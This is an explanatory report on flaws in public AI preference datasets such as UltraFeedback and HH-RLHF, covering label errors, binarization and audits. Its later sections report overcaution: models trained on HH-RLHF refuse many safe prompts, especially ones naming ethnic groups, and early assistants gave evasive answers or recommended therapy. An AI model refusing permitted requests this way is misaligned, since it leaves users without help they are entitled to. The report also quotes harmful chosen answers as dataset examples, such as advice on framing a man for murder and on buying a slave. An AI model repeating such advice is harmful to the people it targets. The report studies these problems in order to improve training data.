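| AlpacaEval | wins against an older OpenAI model, % | 90.60 | 91.42 |
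| MT-Bench | quality of conversation, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| ARC | school science questions | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 84.36 | 84.78 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| TruthfulQA | resistance to common falsehoods | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.74 | 79.40 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 12.74 | 15.16 |
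| DROP | reading comprehension | 9.66 | 8.91 |

Notus leads Zephyr on AlpacaEval by less than a point and trails it slightly on MT-Bench. On the seven tests with reference answers, Notus averages 52.89 and Zephyr 52.15. UltraFeedback contains questions from one of these tests, TruthfulQA, so Argilla warns that neither model's score on it is reliable. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 52.6 and 51.3. Argilla published these scores without margins of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and also wrote the ratings behind both models' training data, so a higher score there may partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

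Even if Notus is better than Zephyr, comparing the two can't show why. Zephyr was trained on faulty overall scores and Notus on averaged aspect ratings, so both the error and the type of score changed. Separating their effects would require a third model, trained in the same way on corrected overall scores. Comparing it with Zephyr would measure the effect of the correction, and comparing it with Notus would measure the effect of the new binarization. Argilla called it an open question which type of score would work better once the data was fixed.

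### Overall score or average rating

Ivison and colleagues partly answered this in 2024. They took a version of UltraFeedback that Argilla had cleaned by hand and stripped of TruthfulQA questions, and binarized its 60,908 prompts both ways. They then used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Meta's Llama 2, on each set of pairs and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

| Category | Before DPO | Overall score | Average rating |
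|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

Averaged ratings did 0.7 points better than overall scores, mainly because of gains in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following. Overall scores were slightly ahead in the other three categories. Using UltraFeedback at all made a bigger difference, raising the average by 3.5 points with overall scores and 4.2 with averaged ratings. Both versions also beat every other dataset in the study, the best of which reached 59.2.

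Ivison and colleagues conclude more generally that datasets with separate ratings for each aspect tend to outperform those with a single overall judgement. Only their UltraFeedback comparison tests this directly, because their other example, HelpSteer, also differs from the datasets it is compared with in its prompts, answers and annotators. The results also come from one family of models that is now old, so they are better evidence about the choices developers faced in 2024 than about what would work best today.

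Cui and colleagues found that their reward models did slightly better with averaged ratings than with overall scores. Most of this advantage came from one of their four tests, a set of human comparisons called WebGPT, where accuracy was 65.2% with averaged ratings and 62.0% with overall scores. On the other three tests, the gap was a point or less. WebGPT was the only test whose dataset did not also contribute training data, so the quality of UltraFeedback's labels may have mattered most there. They suggest that averaged ratings did better because the scoring was more consistent and because rating separate aspects is more precise. The scoring error, which their paper does not mention, could also explain the advantage if they trained on the faulty scores.

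Averaging also involves a judgement that every aspect matters equally. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness and 3 for honesty, while another gets 3, 3, 5 and 5. The second scores higher, with an average of 4.0 against 3.75. If helpfulness counts double, the first scores higher, by 4.0 to 3.8. A developer building a brainstorming assistant might prefer to double helpfulness, while one building a medical assistant might want to give truthfulness more weight than either method does.

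The same issue arises with HelpSteer, which Ivison and colleagues binarized by averaging every rating except verbosity. The average includes complexity, so a more complex answer gets extra credit even when a simpler one would serve the user just as well.

### Choosing the rejected answer

The most common binarized version, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes it, takes the four answers to each prompt and labels the one with the highest overall score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". Some of the resulting pairs contrast an excellent answer with a terrible one, and others contrast two that are nearly equal. Two developers can also follow the same rule and get different pairs, because the draw is random. For prompts affected by the scoring error, the rule labeled a useless answer "chosen", whichever of the other answers was drawn as "rejected".

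*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested several ways of pairing answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. The starting model averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks. Training on random pairs raised that average by 0.046, slightly more than the 0.037 from UltraFeedback's original pairs. A rule called MaxMin, which pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst, raised it by 0.111. Most of MaxMin's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose by 0.289. MaxMin helped less than the original pairs on GSM8K, and it made the model slightly worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit.

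The best pairs for training a chat model may also work poorly for training a reward model. A fourth rule, DeltaQwen, produced the largest average gain on the benchmarks, 0.137. But on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, it added only 0.100, compared with 0.295 for the original pairs and 0.318 for MaxMin.

Some researchers also change the pairs after binarization. *MAPES* (2026), which trains separate parts of a model for different values, keeps 43,080 of the binarized pairs that have complete ratings, favor the chosen answer overall and are not too long. It then assigns each pair to the aspect on which the chosen answer has the largest lead, and drops the pair if the chosen answer leads on none. If helpfulness ties with another aspect, such as honesty, the pair is assigned to helpfulness. The final experiments use 21,828 pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* keeps the binarized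 pairs but replaces GPT-4's preferences with those of another model, PairRM, so that the same model labels both old and newly generated answers. An error rate measured on GPT-4's labels would not apply to that version.

### Whether the labels favor helpfulness over safety

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines what the binarized labels reward by having three automatic scorers pick the better answer in each of 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. The third scorer, the part of ArmoRM that predicts safety, agreed on only 45.2%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels reflect a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

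The general-purpose results are consistent with the roughly 75% agreement that Djuhera and colleagues found using a different reward model. They compare their figure with the 59–68% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges in the UltraFeedback paper, but the two measures aren't equivalent. The human judges could declare a tie, so chance agreement was 33%, whereas a reward model choosing between two answers would match half the labels by chance. Also, only 100 of the 400 comparisons the humans judged came from UltraFeedback.

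The safety result is weaker evidence than it appears. The 45.2% agreement is 226 matches out of 500 pairs, only 24 fewer than guessing would produce on average. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so there may be a real tendency to prefer the less safe answer, but it is small. A safety scorer unrelated to the labels would also match about half of them.

The pairs were also sampled at random, not chosen because helpfulness and safety conflict in them. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, so in many pairs both answers were probably harmless. On a question about vitamin D or a Python function, the safety scores may have reflected irrelevant differences in wording or length. A stronger test would select prompts where the more helpful answer carries a real risk, have people confirm the conflict, and check which answer was labeled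 as preferred.

The earlier choice of what GPT-4 would rate matters more for safety than binarization, where *Helpful or Safe?* places the value choice. None of GPT-4's four aspect ratings measures safety, and the prompt for its overall score named the same four aspects. Changing the weights could make the labels favor honesty or truthfulness, but no formula can recover a safety judgement GPT-4 was never asked to make, so a developer who wants the labels to reflect safety would need new ratings.

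## Relabelling pairs to estimate how many are wrong

GPT-4's written critiques revealed the worst labels in UltraFeedback, but most preference datasets contain nothing similar. An HH-RLHF row has two conversations and one worker's choice, with no score or reason to check the choice against. To estimate how many of those choices are wrong, an auditor needs someone to judge the pairs again.

### Drawing and relabelling a sample

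The auditor first draws pairs at random from the exact version of the dataset being audited. If the dataset has distinct parts, such as HH-RLHF's helpfulness and red-teaming tasks, sampling each part separately gives an estimate for each. Ten pairs from successive turns of one HH-RLHF conversation provide less information than ten unrelated pairs.

The next step is to hide the labels and shuffle which answer comes first, because order may affect even human annotators. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer people read last made a stronger impression. They consider this gap small compared with the position bias of LLM judges, which they put at 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude.

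New raters should apply the same criterion as the original raters, because someone who picks the safer answer is not checking a judgement about helpfulness. They also need a way to record that two answers are tied or both unacceptable. Without one, they have to guess on close pairs, and about half of those guesses will look like disagreements with the label. At least two people should judge each pair independently. If they disagree with each other on 25% of pairs, a similar rate of disagreement with the original rater doesn't show that the original rater was careless.

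Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, ran HH-RLHF through error-finding software sold by their company, Cleanlab, and published two of the pairs it flagged. In one, a user asks how to make a piñata. The chosen answer only describes what a piñata is, while the rejected one explains how to make it. That label is hard to defend if the aim was helpfulness. The second example is less clear, since Mauck and Mueller concede that the chosen answer might suit an assistant meant to act as a dietitian. They found "many more" pairs like these but gave no count. Because the software selected suspicious pairs instead of drawing a random sample, the examples show that errors exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

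### GPT-4's verdicts on HH-RLHF

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu and colleagues relabelled every pair in their copy of HH-RLHF and released a cleaned version called CHH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged each pair four times based on the prompt and both answers, with instructions to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The researchers then sorted the pairs into six types.

| Type | Rule | Training pairs | Share |
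|---|---|---|---|
| Same | GPT-4 picks the chosen answer at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| Opposite | GPT-4 picks the rejected answer at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Vague | GPT-4 picks each answer twice | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| Toxic | the chosen answer is toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| Repetitive | the two answers are identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| Empty | one answer is blank | 54 | 0.1% |

The paper prints the same definition for "same" and "opposite", evidently by mistake, so the rule for "opposite" above is inferred from its results. A short program can confirm, without a judge, that all 602 repetitive and empty pairs are defective. Any estimate of how many of the 20,938 "opposite" labels are wrong depends on how far one trusts GPT-4.

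The 27% may be biased because the prompt always put the human-chosen answer first. If GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, it agreed with the workers too often and the figure is too low; if it favoured the second, the figure is too high. Judging each pair four times in the same order doesn't solve this, since repetition averages out random variation but not a constant bias. Swapping the answers in two of the four runs would have exposed the problem without adding any runs.

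The true number of close pairs is probably much higher than the small number of vague pairs suggests. Liu and colleagues describe vague pairs as ones that even people would struggle to separate. GPT-4 split two against two on 3.1% of pairs, while a judge that tossed a coin each time would do so on 37.5%. This shows that GPT-4 was consistent, but it could have made the same arbitrary choice four times on a close pair.

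Some disagreements may also come from the change of criterion, since Anthropic had not asked its helpfulness workers to give harmlessness equal weight. People disagree with these labels at least as often as GPT-4 does. If every disagreement counted as an error, the error rate would be 37% based on the small check by Bai and colleagues, ten points higher than based on GPT-4's verdicts.

The results for the separate test sets suggest what drives the disagreement.

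| Test set | Pairs | Same | Opposite | Vague | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first batch | 2,341 | 72.9% | 23.0% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Helpfulness, second batch | 2,746 | 64.2% | 30.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Helpfulness, last batch | 1,134 | 51.5% | 42.2% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Harmlessness | 2,307 | 34.6% | 21.0% | 5.0% | 39.1% |

The share of "opposite" pairs almost doubles from the first helpfulness batch to the last. The answers improved over the same period, so later pairs were more likely to contain two good answers. That alone could explain the rise, even if the workers were as careful as before. Because of the rise, a developer who drops every "opposite" pair will lose a larger share of the data from Anthropic's better models.

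### Why the harmlessness test set stands out

GPT-4 found 903 toxic pairs among the 2,307 in the harmlessness test set (39%), but only 634 among the 76,256 training pairs (0.8%). The test rate is high partly because red-teaming conversations tended to get worse as they went on, so both answers were often bad. But a training set drawn from all of HH-RLHF should contain many of these conversations too, so this doesn't fully explain the gap.

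Judging by its row counts, Liu and colleagues' dataset probably contained only helpfulness pairs. Its training set and "mixed" test set are exactly the same sizes as those of *rm-static*, a derived dataset on Hugging Face with 76,256 training rows and 5,103 test rows. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method, lists the sizes of Anthropic's original subsets. The first two helpfulness batches have 2,354 and 2,749 test rows, which add up to 5,103. Their training rows add up to 96,256, exactly 20,000 more than in rm-static. The Hugging Face page describes rm-static as the part of a larger set used for training reward models after supervised fine-tuning, so its maker may have set aside the other 20,000 rows for the fine-tuning.

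GPT-4's verdicts fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues describe the mixed test set as a combination of all four parts of HH-RLHF, but its counts nearly match those of the first two helpfulness test sets together. It has 1,376 "opposite" pairs, compared with their 1,366, and 39 toxic pairs, compared with their 37. The harmlessness rows would have added hundreds more toxic pairs, so the 27% figure almost certainly covers only helpfulness data.

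Anthropic's copy has 160,800 training rows, of which 42,537 are harmlessness rows. If 39% of the harmlessness rows are toxic, as in the test set, that is about 16,600 pairs, and the toxic share of the full training set is about 11% rather than 0.8%.

The label "toxic" may not match the paper's definition. Liu and colleagues define a toxic pair as one with a toxic chosen answer, but their prompt told GPT-4 to decline to choose only if *both* answers were toxic or harmful. A pair with a harmful chosen answer and a harmless rejected one would probably have been labelled "opposite" instead. The 903 toxic pairs are better understood as those in which GPT-4 found neither answer acceptable, and the count probably leaves out pairs in which only the chosen answer was harmful.

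### Labels that a trained reward model contradicts

A cheaper check than relabelling is to see whether a reward model trained on the labels can reproduce them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The first was trained on three other datasets, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. The first gave the chosen answer a higher score in 57% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, and the second in 74%. So even after training on these labels, the second model contradicted 26% of them.

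Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label every conversation for 19 features, including whether it was helpful and whether it was harmless. When only one conversation in a pair had the desired feature, they counted that conversation as the preferred one. The table groups the pairs by whether each reward model agreed with the human label.

| Before training on HH-RLHF | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
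|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 48% | 86% |
| disagrees | agrees | 26% | 74% |
| disagrees | disagrees | 18% | 34% |
| agrees | disagrees | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo's labels gave no preference for 73% of the pairs, so the last column can describe only the other 27%. Weighted by group size, those figures imply that it contradicted about 30% of the human labels on pairs where it had a preference, assuming the undecided pairs were spread evenly. This is close to Liu and colleagues' result, in which GPT-4 contradicted 29% of the labels once vague, toxic and defective pairs are excluded. If the auditor counts ties in the total, however, GPT-4 Turbo's disagreement rate falls from about 30% to about 8%.

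The number of ties depends heavily on the question. GPT-4 was undecided on 3% of pairs when it had to pick a winner, while GPT-4 Turbo's separate yes-or-no labels left 73% undecided. The studies used different model versions and different copies of HH-RLHF, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Yes-or-no labels are too coarse to separate two fairly helpful answers. In the appendix to the earlier version, *SEAL* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo labelled 78% of the chosen conversations helpful and 70% of the rejected ones. Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and often found the answers hard to tell apart.

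An auditor should look first at the third row of the table, where both reward models, and usually GPT-4 Turbo, disagree with the human label. This disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The reward models have only 435 million parameters, so they may fail to detect a valid distinction, such as a factual mistake in a fluent answer, and GPT-4 Turbo may have the same biases. Revel and colleagues found that disagreement was more likely when the rejected answer had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones, which is consistent with mistaken labels. They list confusion in the dataset as one of several possible causes, and warn that some of their feature labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

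### What repeated ratings show in HelpSteer

The original HelpSteer has only one annotator per answer, so it can't be used to check whether a second person would have agreed. HelpSteer2 has several, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used their individual ratings to find pairs on which annotators favoured different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. These made up 24% of about 12,000 pairs. Whichever answer is labelled "chosen" in one of these pairs, at least one annotator preferred the other. Annotators disagreed despite Nvidia's written guidelines, so vague instructions can't be the only source of disagreement.

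Nvidia's filtering hides much of this disagreement from the published figures. For the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw votes had an agreement of 0.489 by weighted Cohen's kappa. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar votes for each pair and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 became −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair was removed. This removed 10% of the pairs and raised agreement to 0.843. Removing another 22%, whose average vote rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878.

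Selecting votes this way creates agreement even where there was none. If five people each choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three will always match. The effect is weaker on Nvidia's six-point scale. HelpSteer3-Preference's agreement of 0.890 was also calculated after a similar selection by Wang and colleagues. Discarding outliers may well produce better training data, but an auditor who wants to know how often people disagree should start from the raw votes.

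Low agreement can also mislead. In HelpSteer2, agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence, even after filtering. Wang and colleagues report that answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. When most answers get nearly full marks, raters often match by chance, and kappa discounts such matches. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that annotators made more mistakes about coherence.

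In HelpSteer2, direct preferences between responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness scores. In 7.4% of cases, however, the comparison came out as a tie even though the scores differed by at least a point. This checks consistency more than accuracy, because an annotator who overlooked a factual error while scoring would probably overlook it again while comparing.

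People also contradict their own earlier ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a public preference dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings reflect no real preference at all, in which case there is no correct label to recover. However, a change in score doesn't necessarily change which answer in a pair wins, since someone in a generous mood may raise both scores.

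The same paper reports that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms contains harm ratings for prompts, so this figure does not estimate how many preference pairs are wrongly labelled.

### Converting disagreement into an error rate

A judge's disagreements include its own mistakes as well as the original raters'. If an auditor knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can separate the two. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong labels that the judge flags, and *f* the share of right labels that it flags by mistake. The total flag rate *F* is then

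F = s·e + f·(1 − e)

and solving for the error rate gives

e = (F − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. If it flags 27% of all pairs, then (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 10% of the labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 pairs, 100 have wrong labels, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 pairs with right labels. Two thirds of its 270 flags are therefore false alarms, and reversing every flagged label would correct 90 errors and introduce 180.

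The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. The figures in the table use the same 27% flag rate and the assumption that the judge still catches 90% of wrong labels.

| Right labels flagged by mistake | Implied share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 15% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 3% |

CHH-RLHF's 27% could therefore reflect a small problem or a severe one. Its six types don't give the judge's error rates. A false-alarm rate near 20% is plausible, since GPT-4 agreed with people only a little over 80% of the time on the questions LMSYS used in 2023, though some of those disagreements may have been human mistakes.

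To measure the judge's mistakes, an auditor can give careful reviewers a random sample of flagged pairs and another of unflagged pairs, without telling them which are which. The reviewers should look up facts and discuss disputed cases. In the example above, they would find wrong labels in about 33% of the flagged pairs and 1.4% of the rest. Weighting these rates by the size of each group gives 0.27 × 0.33 + 0.73 × 0.014, or 10% again. The auditor needs the unflagged sample to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

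Sampling also adds random error. For *n* independent pairs, the 95% margin on a flag rate *F* is about 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n). With 400 pairs and a rate of 27%, it is about 4 points, so the true flag rate probably lies between 23% and 31%. The correction for judge error divides by *s* − *f*, which is 0.7 here, so the estimate of 10% wrong labels has a wider margin of about 6 points. This assumes the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly, and the margin is wider still if those rates also come from a sample.

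Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. Relabelling all 76,256, as Liu and colleagues did, removes the sampling error for that copy but not any bias in the judge. Large samples are most useful for rare defects. A random sample of 400 of those training pairs would include about three that GPT-4 labelled toxic, too few for a useful estimate.

The formula also assumes that every label is either right or wrong, which is doubtful for pairs like the 24% in HelpSteer2 on which annotators took opposite sides. Careful reviewers may still disagree about these pairs after discussing them. An auditor can report unresolved labels as a separate group, alongside those that reviewers confirmed and those they agreed were wrong.

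## Whether the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are harmless

A label can be correct and still favour a bad answer. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user who claims to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder, then proposes a homeless man who is already in jail. The chosen answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick from instead. The rejected answer proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. Reviewers might well agree that the rejected answer is worse, so relabelling this pair would probably find no error, even though no developer would want a model to give either answer.

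The worker who labelled that pair made a relative judgement, ranking one answer against the other. An absolute judgement measures a single answer against a standard, such as whether it helps someone commit a crime. HH-RLHF contains only relative judgements, and the formulas for training reward models and for DPO use only the difference between two answers. These formulas therefore treat a choice between two harmful answers the same as a choice between a harmful answer and a good refusal.

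Harmful preferred answers are riskier when a developer trains a language model to imitate them than when the developer uses the pairs to train a reward model. A reward model has to rank bad answers as well as good ones, so it can learn something even from the murder conversation. The original DPO experiments, however, began by training the language model to copy the chosen answers, which treats every one of them as a good example.

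### Sorting the chosen answers

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, Khaoula Chehbouni, Jonathan Colaço Carr and three colleagues at McGill University and the research institute Mila judged the chosen answers on their own merits. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness data and sorted the assistant's behaviour into three categories. They then hand-labelled about 4,200 conversations, a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen ones.

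| Category | What the assistant does | Share | Implied number in the full 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% | 5,000 |
| Unhelpful | misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% | 18,700 |
| Harmful | answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% | 18,400 |

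In an acceptable conversation, a user calls old people a burden on society, and the assistant replies that this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful one, a user asks for a list of perverse words, and the assistant replies with a line of placeholder text. In a harmful one, a user wants to pay an undocumented worker off the books, and the assistant recommends places online to buy a slave.

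The harmful share is similar to the 39% of harmlessness test pairs in which GPT-4 found neither answer acceptable, although the two figures measure slightly different things. With 4,200 conversations, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the researchers' judgement, because they labelled the conversations themselves and labelled each one only once.

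To check their consistency, Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 400 conversations a second time. The totals were similar, with 184 conversations labelled unhelpful the first time and 183 the second, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. (The second totals add up to 413, so at least one must be a misprint.) But Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which with these totals means the two labels matched on roughly 70% of the conversations. The overall shares are therefore more trustworthy than the label on any one conversation. For example, one annotator found a lukewarm reply about Black Lives Matter harmful, while another found it acceptable.

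The three categories also have no obvious place for a normal answer to an innocent question. Some workers asked such questions, including whether time flows only forward. A sensible reply is neither a refusal nor a failure, but it could count as harmful because the harmful category, read literally, covers explicit answers to the red-teaming query. Chehbouni and colleagues don't explain how they handled these cases.

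They also describe the categories as properties of whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair are identical until the last answer, and workers had deliberately steered the earlier turns towards harm. If an annotator marked a conversation harmful because of an earlier turn, the label is weak evidence that the preferred answer is harmful.

The researchers used their labels to train a classifier, which found a similar distribution across the whole harmlessness set. The classifier learned from the same labels, so this isn't independent confirmation, and it classified only 52% of acceptable conversations correctly. The researchers also hand-labelled the 58 harmlessness examples from Anthropic's data in a small benchmark called HHH. Of these, 62% were acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. A better mix is therefore possible with this kind of material, at least in a set small enough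 for people to select carefully.

### Trivial and grave prompts

Anthropic asked workers to make the assistant "behave badly" and say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things, according to the instructions reproduced in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). It also encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. This was a reasonable way to protect the workers, but it made the severity of the data depend on what each worker chose to ask. One worker asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, while others asked about rape and bestiality.

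Chehbouni and colleagues used a program to group similar prompts into ten clusters, which they named racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant. The clusters describe subject matter better than severity. The "irrelevant" cluster includes both a question about the noises dinosaurs made and a joke that mocks a Hispanic accent.

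HH-RLHF has no labels for the type or severity of harm, so a joke about alphabet soup counts as much in training as a request for help with a violent crime. The "safety bundle" in the paper's title refers to this grouping of unrelated problems under one word. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that leaks of private data, racism and advice on crime need different remedies and expertise. A single assistant has to cope with all of them, which is a good reason to train on them together, but labels for each type would still let a developer check whether improving on one had made another worse.

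The prompts in the two halves of the dataset also mention different groups of people. The researchers searched for 50 identity terms from an earlier study of bias in text classifiers. Words such as "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data. A model trained on both might learn to treat the mention of a religion as a sign of danger.

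### What small models learned

To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three models: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. All three were old and small by the time of the study. The researchers wanted models without extensive safety training, so that any caution could be traced to HH-RLHF. Each model learned from three versions of the data:

- the helpfulness data alone (118,263 training rows)
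- the full dataset (160,800 rows)
- a filtered version without any prompt that contained one of the 50 identity terms (154,076 rows)

The researchers trained for one pass by imitation on the chosen answers, then for two passes with DPO. They then used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. They generated 25 answers to each prompt and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

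| Model | Training data | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | helpfulness only | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | full | 61.24% | 33.74% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | filtered | 49.18% | 23.18% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | helpfulness only | 1.40% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | full | 44.24% | 16.00% | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | filtered | 39.34% | 17.17% | 22.2 |
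| OPT 2.7B | helpfulness only | 0.98% | 0.13% | 0.9 |
| OPT 2.7B | full | 62.54% | 25.95% | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | filtered | 59.30% | 21.41% | 37.9 |

The harmlessness data had a large effect on all three models. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused most unsafe prompts, but it also refused a third of the safe ones. Each model refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones, so the models learned to distinguish them to some extent.

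A search for apologies can count an answer as a refusal even when the model gives no sign of having recognized a danger. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologized, said it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the full GPT-2 model's answers, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the models learned to apologize from the many chosen answers in which the assistant fails to understand, and the examples fit that explanation. The search could also miss refusals that contain no apology, such as when the filtered GPT-2 model was asked about "liquidating" a group of people and urged the user to resolve the situation amicably.

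The dataset did better in a second test. The researchers had each model continue toxic sentences from the web 25 times each and used a classifier to detect toxic output. With GPT-2 Large, 54% of the sentences led to at least one toxic continuation after training on helpfulness data, compared with 16% after training on the full dataset. The other two models improved less, from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49%. The preferences made the models less toxic even though so many chosen answers were harmful, probably because the rejected answers were often worse. Some of the improvement may again come from confused replies, which are rarely toxic.

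### Refusals by identity group

XSTest covers few identity groups, so Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 terms into 25 of its safe prompts and 25 of its unsafe ones. The full GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those with the word "hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Every term went into the same prompts, so the rest of the wording can't explain the gap.

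The researchers note that refusal rates broadly follow how unevenly the terms appear in HH-RLHF, but they give no correlation. The helpfulness-only version refused almost nothing on XSTest, so the refusals themselves must come largely from the harmlessness data. The pattern across groups could still come partly from associations GPT-2 learned from the web text on which OpenAI first trained it.

Filtering lowered the refusal rate for safe prompts with almost every term. But on the main test, it also lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts in all three models, and the gap between the two rates grew only for OPT. The filtered GPT-2 model refused less often in general and was no better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones.

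The filter removed 6,724 rows, about 4% of the training data. If most of them came from the harmlessness half, the models were trained on up to 16% fewer harmlessness examples, which alone might make them refuse less. Chehbouni and colleagues did not train a fourth version with as many rows removed at random from each half as the filter removed, which would have separated this effect from that of the identity terms.

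### How other researchers cite the dataset

Researchers had cited Anthropic's paper more than 1,000 times by the time of the audit, and Hugging Face listed over 200 models trained on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues took the 100 citing papers that Google Scholar ranked most relevant, dropped four, and recorded why the remaining 96 cited the work. Fewer than half were about safety. Only 16 used the dataset itself, eight for safety and eight to test training methods.

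The researchers also searched for terms such as "trade-off" and "tax". Half of the papers mentioned a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually describing reduced helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both give instructions for a murder and refuse to. But refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group doesn't make a model safer, and better data might prevent such refusals. The survey is good evidence that researchers repeat the idea of a trade-off, but it included only 16 papers that used the data, so it can't show how far HH-RLHF itself spread the idea.

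### The case for Anthropic's design

Anthropic had reasons for leaving harm undefined. Bai and colleagues wanted to test whether their training methods worked, and wrote that researchers alone should not decide how AI models ought to behave. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a better dataset. A definition from Anthropic would have put one company's values into every label, but without a definition, a small group of workers in the United States made most of the decisions.

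Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmful answer so that they could pursue an attack as far as it would go, which was useful for studying how models fail. Early versions had asked workers to provoke harm while picking the least harmful answer. Some workers found this confusing and made mistakes, so that approach would have needed clearer instructions and might have produced more wrong labels.

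Chehbouni and colleagues call a choice between two harmful answers an "illusion of choice", which is a little too strong. Anthropic's workers could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, and Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker's rating was above the weakest level of preference. The workers therefore saw some difference between the answers in every remaining pair, even if both were bad.

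Bai and colleagues had also predicted much of what the audit later found. They warned that their harmlessness data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, because models could learn from it what to avoid but seldom how to reply well to a harmful request. A model could score well by saying that it couldn't answer. Some of their earlier models had recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised others to have workers choose the better answer at each turn. The audit added a measurement of how rare good replies were.

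Anthropic changed its approach within the year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Anthropic now wanted an assistant that would still refuse to help with unethical requests but would always explain why.

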